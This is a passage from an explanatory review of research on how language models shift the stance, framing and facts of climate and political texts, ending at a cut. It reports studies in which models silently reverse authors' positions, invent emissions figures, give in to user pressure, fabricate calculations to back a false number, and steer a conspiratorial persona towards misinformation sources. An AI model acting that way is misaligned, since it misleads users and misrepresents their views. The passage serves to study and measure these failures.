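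The sceptical average comes from a few rough, often sarcastic tweets, so a rewrite may lie further from it simply because it is more polished. The classifiers also have no neutral category. If a model removes the sarcasm and the hashtag and leaves a bland remark about ice, the classifier must still score it on one side of 0.5. In one of the published atheism flips, a post denying that Jesus was real became a remark that his story still inspires people "whether you believe in his divinity or not", which scored 0.11, firmly against atheism. In a later experiment, the researchers dropped these classifiers because too many of the texts were neutral.

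The direction of the climate result is probably right, but its size is uncertain. When the researchers told Gemma 3 12B that it supported conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected directions, so they do respond to content. An error that affected both directions equally also couldn't produce 14.9% one way and 0.6% the other. Some of the flips, however, are likely to be posts that lost their position without gaining the opposite one. There were also few sceptical posts. If a model flipped some posts every time and others never, a rate of 50% from 26 posts would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. People would have to label a sample of the rewritten climate posts to settle the matter.

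### From one post to a whole network

A small shift in each post could add up if many people use the same editor. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this with a standard equation for how opinions spread. At each step, a person's opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, with weight λ (their stubbornness), and the opinions their contacts appear to hold, with weight 1 − λ. In the simplest version, the AI editor changes each contact's apparent opinion from *x* to *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the opinion the editor pulls towards and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull.

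If everyone is equally stubborn, uses the editor, and has as much total influence on others as others have on them, the average opinion eventually shifts by the editor's one-off effect multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose λ is 0.3, *m* is 0.9, the average opinion is 0.4 and the editor pulls posts towards 0.8. One round of editing raises the average by 0.04. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the lasting shift is nearly 0.08. The shift grows because people respond to edited posts, then write new posts that the editor changes again.

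In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with 60% of them always using Gemma 3 12B, the shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. This result comes from an equation, and nobody has measured such a shift among real users, who can reject an edit or stop using the tool. The study was modelled partly on LinkedIn's post-improvement feature, which LinkedIn dropped in 2026.

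The same researchers also showed that one line in a prompt can change the position of generated text. They reproduced the "Explain this post" feature on X, in which Grok adds context to a user's post, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Of Grok's statements about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of its statements about pro-life posts, most supported the post and 4% opposed it. X's instructions to Grok included "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without that guideline, the difference between pro-choice and pro-life posts was no longer statistically significant. The test didn't cover climate posts, where challenging the mainstream could mean challenging a settled finding.

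### Five positions on 112 proposals

A text can also stay on the same side of an issue but take a stronger or weaker position. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stance Drift* using 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax" and "We should protect Antarctica". Most are proposals for action with plausible arguments on both sides, so the results concern opinions more than facts.

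The researchers gave a model a proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" through "neutral" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument expressing that position in at most 100 words. In a second call, with no record of the first, the same model classified the position the argument expressed. They did this 100 times for each position on each proposition. The stance preservation rate is the share of trials in which the two positions matched, averaged over all five assigned positions. Random guessing would score 20%.

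None of the nine models exceeded 70% with the basic prompts. The table shows how often two of them returned each starting position, and GPT-5.4's results when it had to check its work as an impartial reviewer and reason for longer.

| Starting position | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with review and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Agree | 60% | 15% | 72% |
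| Neutral | 80% | 70% | 61% |
| Disagree | 17% | 14% | 67% |
| Disagree strongly | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Average | 69% | 59% | 78% |

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong positions but rarely preserved moderate ones. It turned most moderate arguments into strong ones on the same side, as it did with the fuel tax. Only about 2% of its trials, averaged over the four non-neutral positions, ended on the opposite side, so its score of 59% mainly reflects changes in strength.

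In all nine models, moderate positions became strong more often than strong positions became moderate, and for GPT-5.4 the difference was more than a hundredfold. A 100-word argument has little room to express doubt, so two careful readers might disagree about whether it shows agreement or strong agreement. But if the labels were simply hard to tell apart, shifts in both directions would be about equally common.

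Models varied widely in how often they preserved neutral positions. A small Google model, gemma-3n-E4B, preserved 92% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo preserved only 31%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 worse at preserving neutral positions but better at preserving moderate ones. The settings that work best for an opinion piece on a fuel tax may therefore not work best for a balanced account of it.

The other remedies helped little. Adding three worked examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompts left its score at 57%, and asking it to check its own work raised that to 59%. GPT-5.4 scored 64% with the impartial-reviewer prompt alone, and most of its improvement came from the additional reasoning.

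### Changes in writing and changes in reading

A position can change when the first call writes the argument or when the second call reads it. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues had nine people label 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". The position had changed in writing if the label most people chose differed from the starting position, and in reading if the model's label differed from the one most people chose. Some arguments changed at both stages.

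| Starting position | Changed in writing | Changed in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agree | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Disagree | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

When GPT-5.4 was asked to agree moderately that people should abandon AI, every argument it wrote disagreed. One began "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The model had no trouble arguing strongly for abandoning AI, so a general reluctance can't be the reason. More likely, mild support for an extreme proposal is hard to express, and a model that softens "abandon" ends up with "regulate". Climate propositions such as "We should ban petrol cars" could cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues noticed that propositions containing words such as "ban" often coincided with flips or misreadings.

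People read the moderate arguments against abandoning AI as moderate, as intended, but GPT-5.4 classified all 20 as strong. People also read most of the neutral arguments as neutral, but the model classified a call for oversight and safeguards as opposition to abandoning AI. A low preservation rate therefore exaggerates how much the text has changed, at least for readers who don't use a model to interpret it.

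This comparison covers one proposition and one model, so the proportions may differ for others. Individual people matched the majority label 74% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favours the people because their own votes helped form the majority, but this advantage is too small to explain the gap.

### Company reports with invented progress

In the studies of posts and debates, researchers told the models to preserve the author's meaning. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) instead told GPT-4o-mini to "greenwash" 100 European companies' answers about their emissions targets by making each company seem more environmentally driven. The answers came from CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures.

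Each answer had three versions. The first had no limits. The second had to follow a rule in the prompt against turning planned actions into completed ones or targets into results. The third had to follow the same rule and keep the original length.

One company had written, in broken English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigeration gas. Without limits, the model wrote that the company had already cut its use by 10%. With the accuracy rule, it dropped that figure but added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies", which the original didn't mention. With the length limit, it only tidied the wording.

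The accuracy rule didn't always work even on figures. Chuang and colleagues found fabricated claims in several answers written under it, especially percentages for emissions cuts, but they don't give a count. The rule's wording may partly explain this. It forbade the model to present plans as achievements but not to add new figures or actions, and the same prompt asked for "measurable progress". A model can do that only by finding a number in the original or inventing one. Keeping the length fixed seemed to reduce invention, probably by leaving less room for additions, though the model sometimes replaced useful details with platitudes.

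These results show that a general instruction about accuracy can fail when the rest of the prompt rewards embellishment. They don't show how often an ordinary request to tidy a report produces false figures, because the study used one small model from 2024 and prompted it to write a misleading text. A company that uses a model to edit its disclosure should compare every number and every action reported as complete with the original, because an invented 10% cut is easy to miss beside a real 25% target.

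### Headlines rewritten for sceptics

A rewrite can also deliberately change a text's framing while trying to keep its facts. People who doubt climate science often avoid articles about it. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, had Llama 3 70B write new headlines for 58 news articles. They prompted it for five headlines that were true to the article and "not inconsistent" with the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. The model chose the one least at odds with those beliefs, then judged whether it was misleading. The process repeated until the model had chosen a new headline and judged it not misleading.

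The researchers then showed the headlines to 302 sceptics and dropped 11 that failed to make the articles more appealing. A professional fact-checker read the other 47 articles and assessed whether each headline was accurate and whether it represented the article. The researchers kept the 28 headlines that received a yes on both questions and scored at least 4 out of 5 for how accurately they represented the article.

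The fact-checker rejected 19 of the 47 headlines (40%) that the model had judged not to be misleading. The researchers set a strict standard, so some of the 19 may have had only minor faults, and another fact-checker might have decided differently. Still, the model's approval of its own headlines could not replace review by a person who had read the article.

Some of the new headlines leave out climate change. "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies". More troublingly, "Climate science is sound. Satellite timelapse does not disprove sea level rise" became "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise". Both versions can be true to the same article, but the first rejects a sceptical argument, while someone who reads only the second could take it as support for one. People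 often see a headline without opening the article, so it should not mislead when read alone.

In an experiment with 1,999 Americans on a simulated social media site, the 28 new headlines raised sceptics' upvotes by 11 percentage points. Bookmarks rose by 7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant among sceptics alone. After reading one article, participants moved slightly towards the scientific consensus, by 0.8 to 2.7 points on scales of 0 to 100, whichever kind of headline they had seen. The new headlines may therefore help by getting more sceptics to read an article, rather than by making it more persuasive. There was also some evidence that sceptics more often regretted bookmarking articles with the new headlines, possibly because the articles were more alarming than they had expected from the headlines.

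### What models propose when nobody states an aim

These studies had an original text or an assigned position to compare the output with. Often there is neither, and the model supplies the position itself. *EcoEval* (Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) had eight models design US climate policy by choosing values for 16 settings, such as a coal tax or a subsidy for electric transport. The prompt didn't say what the policy should achieve. The models generally chose values that would cut emissions compared with current policy. The exceptions involved population growth and taxes on bioenergy and nuclear power.

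This is weaker evidence of a green leaning than it appears. The words "climate policy" already suggest an aim, and many of the permitted ranges are skewed toward it. The coal tax could go from a subsidy of $15 a ton to a tax of $100, and the carbon price from zero to $250. A model that picked the middle of every range would tax coal at $42.50 a ton and price carbon at $125. By contrast, the ranges for bioenergy and nuclear power were centered on zero, and these are two of the three settings where some models departed from the pattern. A fairer test would balance all the ranges and ask for an "energy policy" or an "economic policy".

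People who want to cut emissions can still disagree about how quickly and by what means. In a study published in *Environmental Research Letters*, a team led by Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. TUN's *Study Uncovers Biases in AI Chatbots’ Environmental Discussions* lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the chatbots. Earth Hero's *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?* quotes the study's conclusion that "chatbots are prone to proposing incremental solutions to environmental challenges". The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* adds that the chatbots stressed what governments should do and played down businesses, investors and social justice. They also favoured Western science and largely ignored Indigenous and local knowledge.

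Earth Hero asked chatbots similar questions and got similar suggestions, including renewable energy, efficiency and electric transport. None of the answers addressed the need to cut emissions by nearly half by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 °C. Each suggestion was sound, but a reader could not tell whether all of them together would be enough.

Preferring small steps isn't a factual error, since how fast to act is partly a question of values. It becomes frame drift when someone asks for the full range of options and gets only the modest ones. Although the chatbots in van der Ven's study are several generations old, more recent evidence suggests that part of the pattern may persist. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models' general attitudes largely match the scientific consensus on sustainability, but it also cites 2025 work in which models rarely held investors accountable for environmental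 damage.

In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven worries that readers who accept such answers uncritically will support ineffective measures, and that advertising in chatbots could add a commercial slant. Users can avoid much of the problem by stating their aim. The prompt "List the options for halving transport emissions by 2035, including ones that would be unpopular" leaves much less for the model to fill in than "How can we fix transport emissions?"

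### When a shift towards the evidence is a correction

On climate change, most stance flips move a text closer to the science, but whether they are corrections depends on whose view the text presents. If a teacher asks for a worksheet and supplies notes that blame recent warming on the sun, the worksheet should depart from the notes, because its readers want to know about the climate rather than the teacher's opinion. If the same teacher asks a model to polish a post for their own account, a version that blames fossil fuels is more accurate about the climate but misrepresents the teacher's view.

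Better grammar and a sharper opening may help a sceptical post convince more people, so a company could reasonably refuse to edit posts that contain misinformation. The model can refuse openly, or it can fix the grammar and point out the false claim. Either way, the author knows what the model did and can decide what to do next. If the model silently reverses the post's position, it prevents the false post only when the author doesn't notice, and the author then publishes an opinion they don't hold.

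These reversals aren't the result of fact-checking either. The models that moved climate posts towards the evidence also moved posts about abortion and nuclear energy, where evidence alone can't settle who is right, and they sometimes moved accurate climate posts towards scepticism. The melting-ice rewrite moved closer to the scientific consensus by referring to research that the author hadn't mentioned. Relying on such shifts to correct errors would fix some, but it would also introduce new errors and change many opinions.

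The right treatment therefore depends on both the request and the kind of claim:

| Request | False statement about a settled finding | Opinion about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a subject to readers | Correct it and tell the user | Describe the main positions |
| Polish the user's own post | Keep the position and point out the error, or decline openly | Keep its side and strength |
| Summarise somebody else's article | Attribute the claim to the article and add a separate note | Report it as the article's view |

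Many texts mix factual claims with value judgments. Someone might write to a newspaper that "warming is natural, so the new fuel tax is a waste of money". A good editor would tell the writer that the claim about warming contradicts the evidence and leave the opposition to the tax alone. The writer could then argue that the tax is unfair to rural people, which is a legitimate position on a question of values. If a model returned a letter supporting the tax, it would correct the false statement but also remove the opinion the writer wanted to publish.

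## What happens when the user disagrees or wants something false

When a model rewrites a sceptical post, it often moves the text towards the scientific consensus. But a user who disputes a correct answer in conversation can push the model's text away from it. This is called sycophancy, and it can affect anyone who drafts a text with a chatbot over several messages.

A model that agrees with a user who says burning fossil fuels has warmed the planet is being accurate, not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. Another way to separate sycophancy from appropriate agreement is to present a model with both sides of a question. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that on tea versus coffee, a matter of taste,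 the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. On climate change, a matter of settled fact, it agreed with one side 95% of the time and the other 5.6%. The test used 20 trials for each side and doesn't show what happens when a user persists.

### Why training rewards agreement

A person comparing two answers about ocean heat may be unable to check the figures, but can easily see which answer matches their own view. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to score highly with it. Over many rounds of adjustment, people's slight preference for agreement can lead the language model to regularly agree with users. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, credit a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues with tracing sycophancy partly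 to this kind of training.

The preference for agreeable answers is weak. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. In two, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28% to 36% of pairs and less agreeable in 20% to 25%. In the third, the two shares were almost equal. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, but on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers, voters clearly favoured agreement even with refuted claims about morals and relationships.

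But training on sensible preferences could still teach a model to agree with users whether or not they are right. If most users' claims are correct, the better answer will usually be the one that agrees with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this possibility but didn't train a model on the comparisons to test it.

Some developers use a judge model instead of people to score answers during training, and the judge's instructions can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but the rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model on each set of rules, and other copies on rules for the opposite quality.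 The first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy, and 20 random ones gave mixed results. The experiment shows one way sycophancy can arise, but the small difference suggests that most of this model's sycophancy had other causes.

### Fifteen models under pressure

In a separate test, presented alongside their accuracy results in November 2026, the UNESCO and UCL researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. Global Issues reports that the challenges escalated from simple disagreement to claimed expertise and then to fabricated evidence.

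Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model gave way at some point, though not on every answer, or accuracy would have fallen to almost nothing. Some endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Kitson quotes Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, calling this a design flaw because models "are incentivised to agree with their user".

The most widely repeated figure from the test, "eight in ten", is the share of concessions that came at the first sign of disagreement. Das reports it correctly, and EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) likewise limits it to cases where a model eventually abandoned a correct answer. Kitson instead wrote that eight out of ten systems changed their responses, which makes it a share of models. Others could easily mistake it for a share of all answers.

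Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and loses 33 points under pressure, the middle of the reported range. If no wrong answer becomes right, the results look like this:

| What happened to the answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | 10 |
| Right, then changed at the first challenge | 26 |
| Right, then changed at a later challenge | 7 |
| Right throughout | 57 |

Only 29% of the 90 correct answers changed after the first challenge, though these made up eight in ten of the 33 that changed in total. This is still a serious failure rate, because the user gave no reason for disagreeing.

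By these numbers, asking "Are you sure?" is also a poor way to check a draft. Even if asking fixed all ten wrong answers, it would spoil 26 right ones. An editor who sees the model change its answer learns little about whether the original sentence was wrong, and should check a source instead.

The eight-in-ten figure doesn't show that plain disagreement is more persuasive than claimed expertise or fake evidence, because the later challenges came only after the first had changed the least stable answers. A fair comparison would try each kind of pressure in a new conversation. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared kinds of pressure on five models that handle both images and text. A plain statement swayed their reasoning more often than an appeal to authority or social pressure did, so mild disagreement may be effective in its own right.

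### Wrong numbers and simple questions

EcoEval, a 2025 benchmark, tested sycophancy with numerical questions, such as what the average concentration of carbon dioxide was in 2024. Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked each question neutrally, then asked it again with a wrong number included as the user's belief. They made the wrong numbers by multiplying the true value by −0.5, 0.5 or 2. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it moved from the model's neutral answer towards the user's number.

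In another version, the user replied to the model's answer by either expressing disbelief or saying they had read a figure twice the true one.

| What the user did | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| Put half the true number in the question, with the sign reversed | 10.56% |
| Put half the true number in the question | 31.67% |
| Put double the true number in the question | 18.89% |
| Replied that the answer didn't seem true | 8.3% |
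| Replied with a number double the true one | 22.8% |

Plausible false numbers misled the models more often than absurd ones. Reversing a number's sign often produces nonsense, such as a negative concentration of carbon dioxide. Doubling can also produce an impossible number, such as a percentage above 100, but a halved percentage always looks possible. This may be why halved numbers misled the models more often than doubled ones.

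Models sometimes accepted a user's correction even when the number was impossible. Llama 4 Scout correctly answered that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010. When the user replied that the right figure was 180, Llama made up a series of incorrect calculations that ended at 180% and accepted that figure. This is worse than simply conceding, because a hurried reader might mistake the false justification for a real calculation. Grok 4, by contrast, rejected a user's claim that carbon dioxide had reached 843.5 parts per million, twice the true level, and named the agencies that measure it.

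Models changed their answers almost three times as often when the user proposed a different number as when the user simply disagreed. One reason is that a proposed number gives the model a specific answer to adopt, whereas if the user only says "I don't think that is true", the model has to find another figure itself.

Stating a wrong belief had almost no effect on models' accuracy on simple yes-or-no questions. Eight models averaged 97% on 20 of these questions, and 96% when the question included a wrong belief. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with the wrong belief included. Claude had said that deforestation emits less than passenger cars, but then corrected a user who expressed the same belief. Users may find it harder to change a model's answer when its training text repeats that answer often than when the answer is an exact figure.

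EcoEval is small. The percentages for the numerical questions are consistent with 180 answers, from 20 questions put to nine models (the eight in the main count, plus GPT-5). If so, one question that misled every model would raise a rate by five points. The judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, was also among the more sycophantic models in the test. Models differed widely, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 nano adopted false information in more than half of cases.

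### Why the two tests give different rates

Plain disagreement changed 8.3% of answers in EcoEval, while the first challenge in the UNESCO and UCL test changed about 29% of correct answers. Both figures describe a single challenge, so the number of challenges can't explain the gap. That number matters more for the total fall of 31 to 35 points, which came after repeated pressure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that repeated opinions changed more answers than a single one in all three small models it tested. But repeated pressure isn't always more effective. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Grok 4.2's reasoning gave way 37% of the time when the pressure came in a single message and 11% of the time when it came over several.

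The choice of models probably matters more. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Llama 3.1 8B changed 38.6% of its answers when users pushed back without giving a reason, while Gemma 2 9B changed 0.8%. With differences that large, the average depends heavily on which models a tester includes.

The tests also measure different things. UNESCO and UCL measured lost accuracy, which includes any switch from a right answer to a wrong one. EcoEval measured movement towards the user's position, and its simulated user objected whether or not the first answer was right. The form of the question may matter too. Telling a model it is wrong leaves only one or two other answers if the question offers two or three, but many if the question is numerical.

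Neither test gives a general rate of sycophancy in climate text. The UNESCO and UCL result is more relevant to a long argument with a determined user, while EcoEval is more relevant to a request that contains a wrong figure by mistake, such as an outdated number the writer pasted into the prompt.

### Requests for invented data

Some users knowingly ask for false content. Writing it comes from the same readiness to comply as sycophancy, but differs in that the model isn't endorsing a mistaken belief. EcoEval tested this by asking eight models for climate content based on invented data or false narratives. Some requests were for denialist content, others for alarmist content that exaggerated climate change. The table shows how often the models refused.

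| Type of text | Denialist | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | 16.67% | 9.17% |
| Scientific paper | 19.05% | 10.00% |
| Tweet | 20.83% | 22.50% |

The models complied with roughly 80% or more of requests. They refused to write denialist articles and papers almost twice as often as alarmist ones, but refused both kinds of tweets at about the same rate. Developers and testers who look only for denial will miss alarmist falsehoods. A fabricated study that exaggerates warming is just as false as one that denies it, and it gives sceptics a real example of invented climate science.

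Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model that refused more than half of the requests. As one of eight models, it could account for up to 12.5 points of each rate in the table, and the typical model refused less often than the table suggests. But Claude 4 Sonnet was also among the models that most easily adopted a user's wrong number in conversation, so frequent refusals don't show that a model will keep a correct answer when a user disputes it.

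Newer models may refuse more often. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that in 2026 Anthropic tested how often its Claude Opus 4.6 produced content that could be used in academic fraud. The model did so about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3. The test covered research in general and used different requests from EcoEval's, so its rates don't show how much refusals of false climate content have changed since EcoEval.

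### When a chatbot knows who is asking

A model can adapt its answer before the user has said anything about the subject. Global Witness, which investigates and campaigns on climate and human rights abuses, tested this during the COP30 climate conference in November 2025 and described the results in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025).

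The testers gave ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok one of two self-descriptions. One persona liked scientists, accepted vaccines and trusted mainstream media. The other disliked scientists, thought Covid-19 wasn't real, and preferred online influencers. Neither description mentioned climate change. The testers then asked each chatbot the same seven questions, including whether to worry more about the climate or the economy and whom to trust on climate.

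According to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025), all three gave the conventional persona reasonably balanced and reliable information. Their answers to the conspiratorial persona differed:

- Grok called the climate crisis uncertain and recommended "a solid line-up of climate truth-tellers", several of whom a fact-checking organisation lists as sources of climate misinformation. It also attributed to the UN's food agency a projection of food shortages under net zero policies that the testers could not find.
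- ChatGPT stated the scientific consensus and recommended climate scientists, but it added some sceptics, with warnings that other scientists dispute their claims.
- Meta AI gave both personas much the same information.

Grok also offered, without being asked, to make a social media post more outrageous.

Global Witness ran a small audit, using two personas to ask three chatbots seven questions each. That gives 42 main answers, plus the follow-ups the testers accepted. One set of conversations can't show how often Grok would respond this way, and the published account gives examples rather than counts. Some of the questions invited personalisation by asking what would interest the user or get the most engagement, and the conspiratorial persona is extreme.

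The testers sometimes objected to opinions as well as falsehoods. They criticised Grok for suggesting a post in favour of funding carbon capture, a policy that informed people disagree about. The invented projection is much stronger evidence than that post. A chatbot can reasonably choose different examples for different readers, but it should give them all the same facts.

Grok did better in EcoEval, where Grok 4 was among the models that best resisted wrong numbers, but defending a figure is a different task from choosing trustworthy sources. EcoEval also used the developer interface, while Global Witness used the public chatbots, which may have different system prompts. Grok had given "both sides" answers without any persona earlier in 2025, so the persona doesn't explain all of its departures from the evidence.

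Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the same effect in a larger and better controlled study, though not on climate in particular. They wrote 3,298 messages in which fictional users invited agreement, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph description of the user. Placing a matching description just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference.

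The models also agreed most with users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement. Without any description, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from these users and 14% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement. A sceptic who wants an argument may therefore be less likely to get a correction than a curious reader.

### Long conversations and real users

Many chatbots now keep notes on earlier conversations, so small concessions can accumulate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed conversations of about 32,000 tokens before the test messages. Conversations that revealed a user's personality and views raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different fictional user. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. The content of a conversation therefore seems to matter more than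 its length. A writer has more reason to start a fresh conversation after an hour of sharing opinions with a chatbot than after an hour of working on spreadsheets.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) covers much longer periods, using 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each on health, politics, personal values and products. The user met new evidence in only some sessions. After each session, a model estimated what the user now believed, and the researchers compared its estimate with human judgements. They concluded that the models best at following real changes of mind were worst at resisting drift. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81.

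The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it looks, because the formula for drift penalizes a model whenever its estimate moves in the same direction as the user's belief, even if the model is accurately following a small, real change. A second measure avoids this problem. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42, so both responded more to evidence than to conversation alone. *BeliefShift* is still only indirect evidence about drift in climate conversations, because the models are old, none of the four subjects was climate, and a model's estimate of a user's beliefs isn't the same as what it would tell that user.

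Users don't all believe what a chatbot tells them. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change, then analysed the conversations and the participants' ratings of how credible the answers were. The ratings depended mainly on the participants themselves. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger gave higher ratings. A positive tone and richer content in the text also went with higher ratings.

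These are correlations, and Wang didn't measure whether ChatGPT gave in when users disagreed. But they suggest that users' sense of what is credible does little to protect them from sycophancy. People who reject the consensus are more likely to distrust a correct answer, which gives them a reason to challenge it. If the model then gives in, a pleasant tone may make its new answer more believable.

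### When a model should change its answer

The UNESCO and UCL test challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even though it would also reject users' corrections when it was wrong. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, for counting every changed answer as sycophancy, even when the user's argument justified the change.

Even a bare objection can be evidence, if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much it should count:

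odds that the answer is right, after the objection = odds before × (chance of an objection to a right answer / chance of an objection to a wrong answer)

Suppose users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Each objection then divides the odds by three.

| Chance the answer is right, before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
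| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 333 to 1 | 99.7% |

A user's objection is a good reason for a model to reconsider a local temperature it was unsure of, but it should hardly affect the answer that carbon dioxide is the main driver of recent warming. Repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, because someone who objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right. When a user denies climate change, an objection may not be evidence of an error at all, since people with firm opinions also object to correct answers.

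*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats the same rule as an ideal and finds that reducing sycophancy can make models less responsive to context in general. That would be a problem for a writer who gives the model a new report and expects the model to use it.

Ma and colleagues designed a test that separates the two behaviours. When a model's first answer was right, the simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with relevant evidence. In another version, the user presented the same evidence as their own opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

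| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected, given a reference note | Wrong answers corrected, given the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned right answers more readily than they corrected wrong ones. Qwen3 was much more selective, but it also missed nearly half of the corrections. On questions about common misconceptions, which most resemble climate myths, none of the models corrected more than about 17% of its wrong answers after reading the note. The notes for those questions came from Wikipedia pages and may have been less direct than the others.

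Training the models to resist pressure often made them worse at accepting evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, it reduced the rate at which Llama 3.1 abandoned right answers by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model corrected wrong ones by about 50 points. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same method improved both resistance to pressure and acceptance of evidence. Training for both goals at once reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. These are small models, and larger ones may be better at distinguishing pressure from evidence.

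The test also has a gap. Its evidence always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted anything resembling a reference would do well on corrections. The fabricated evidence in the UNESCO and UCL test would catch that model. A fuller test of climate answers would combine the two approaches:

| First answer | User's reply | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Disagrees without a reason | Keep the answer and explain the evidence |
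| Right | Claims to be an expert | Keep the answer and ask for a source |
| Right | Cites an invented study | Keep the answer and say that it can't confirm the study |
| Wrong | Disagrees without a reason | Check the answer again |
| Wrong | Supplies a sound source | Correct the answer |

A tester should report each row separately, because an average could hide whether a model changes its answer for every user or for none. The invented study is the hardest case for a model without search, which may be unable to tell it from a real paper published after its training ended. The model can still reply that one study rarely overturns an assessment based on thousands, and leave it to the user to provide the paper.

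## Keeping many generated texts on the intended subject

People who use language models to generate thousands of test questions, survey items or training examples usually can't read them all, so they may miss off-topic texts that someone working on a single draft with a chatbot would notice. They use models mainly because generation is fast. *Countering Misinformation via Emotional Response Generation* (Russo, Kaszefski-Yaschuk and colleagues, 2023) reports that one timed annotator could write about 80 short social media posts an hour from scratch, while the study's annotators could check and correct 200 to 250 generated posts in the same time.

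Subject drift matters most in these batches because it distorts whatever the batch is for. Suppose 15 of the 100 questions in a climate test are about geography or the energy industry. A model that answers 90% of the climate questions and 60% of the others correctly will score 85.5%, and readers can't tell from the score that some questions were off topic. A survey with stray items measures opinions that nobody meant to ask about, and a model trained on stray examples learns something unintended. One prompt usually produces the whole batch, so a fault in the prompt can affect hundreds of texts.

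### From 129 articles to 5,404 questions

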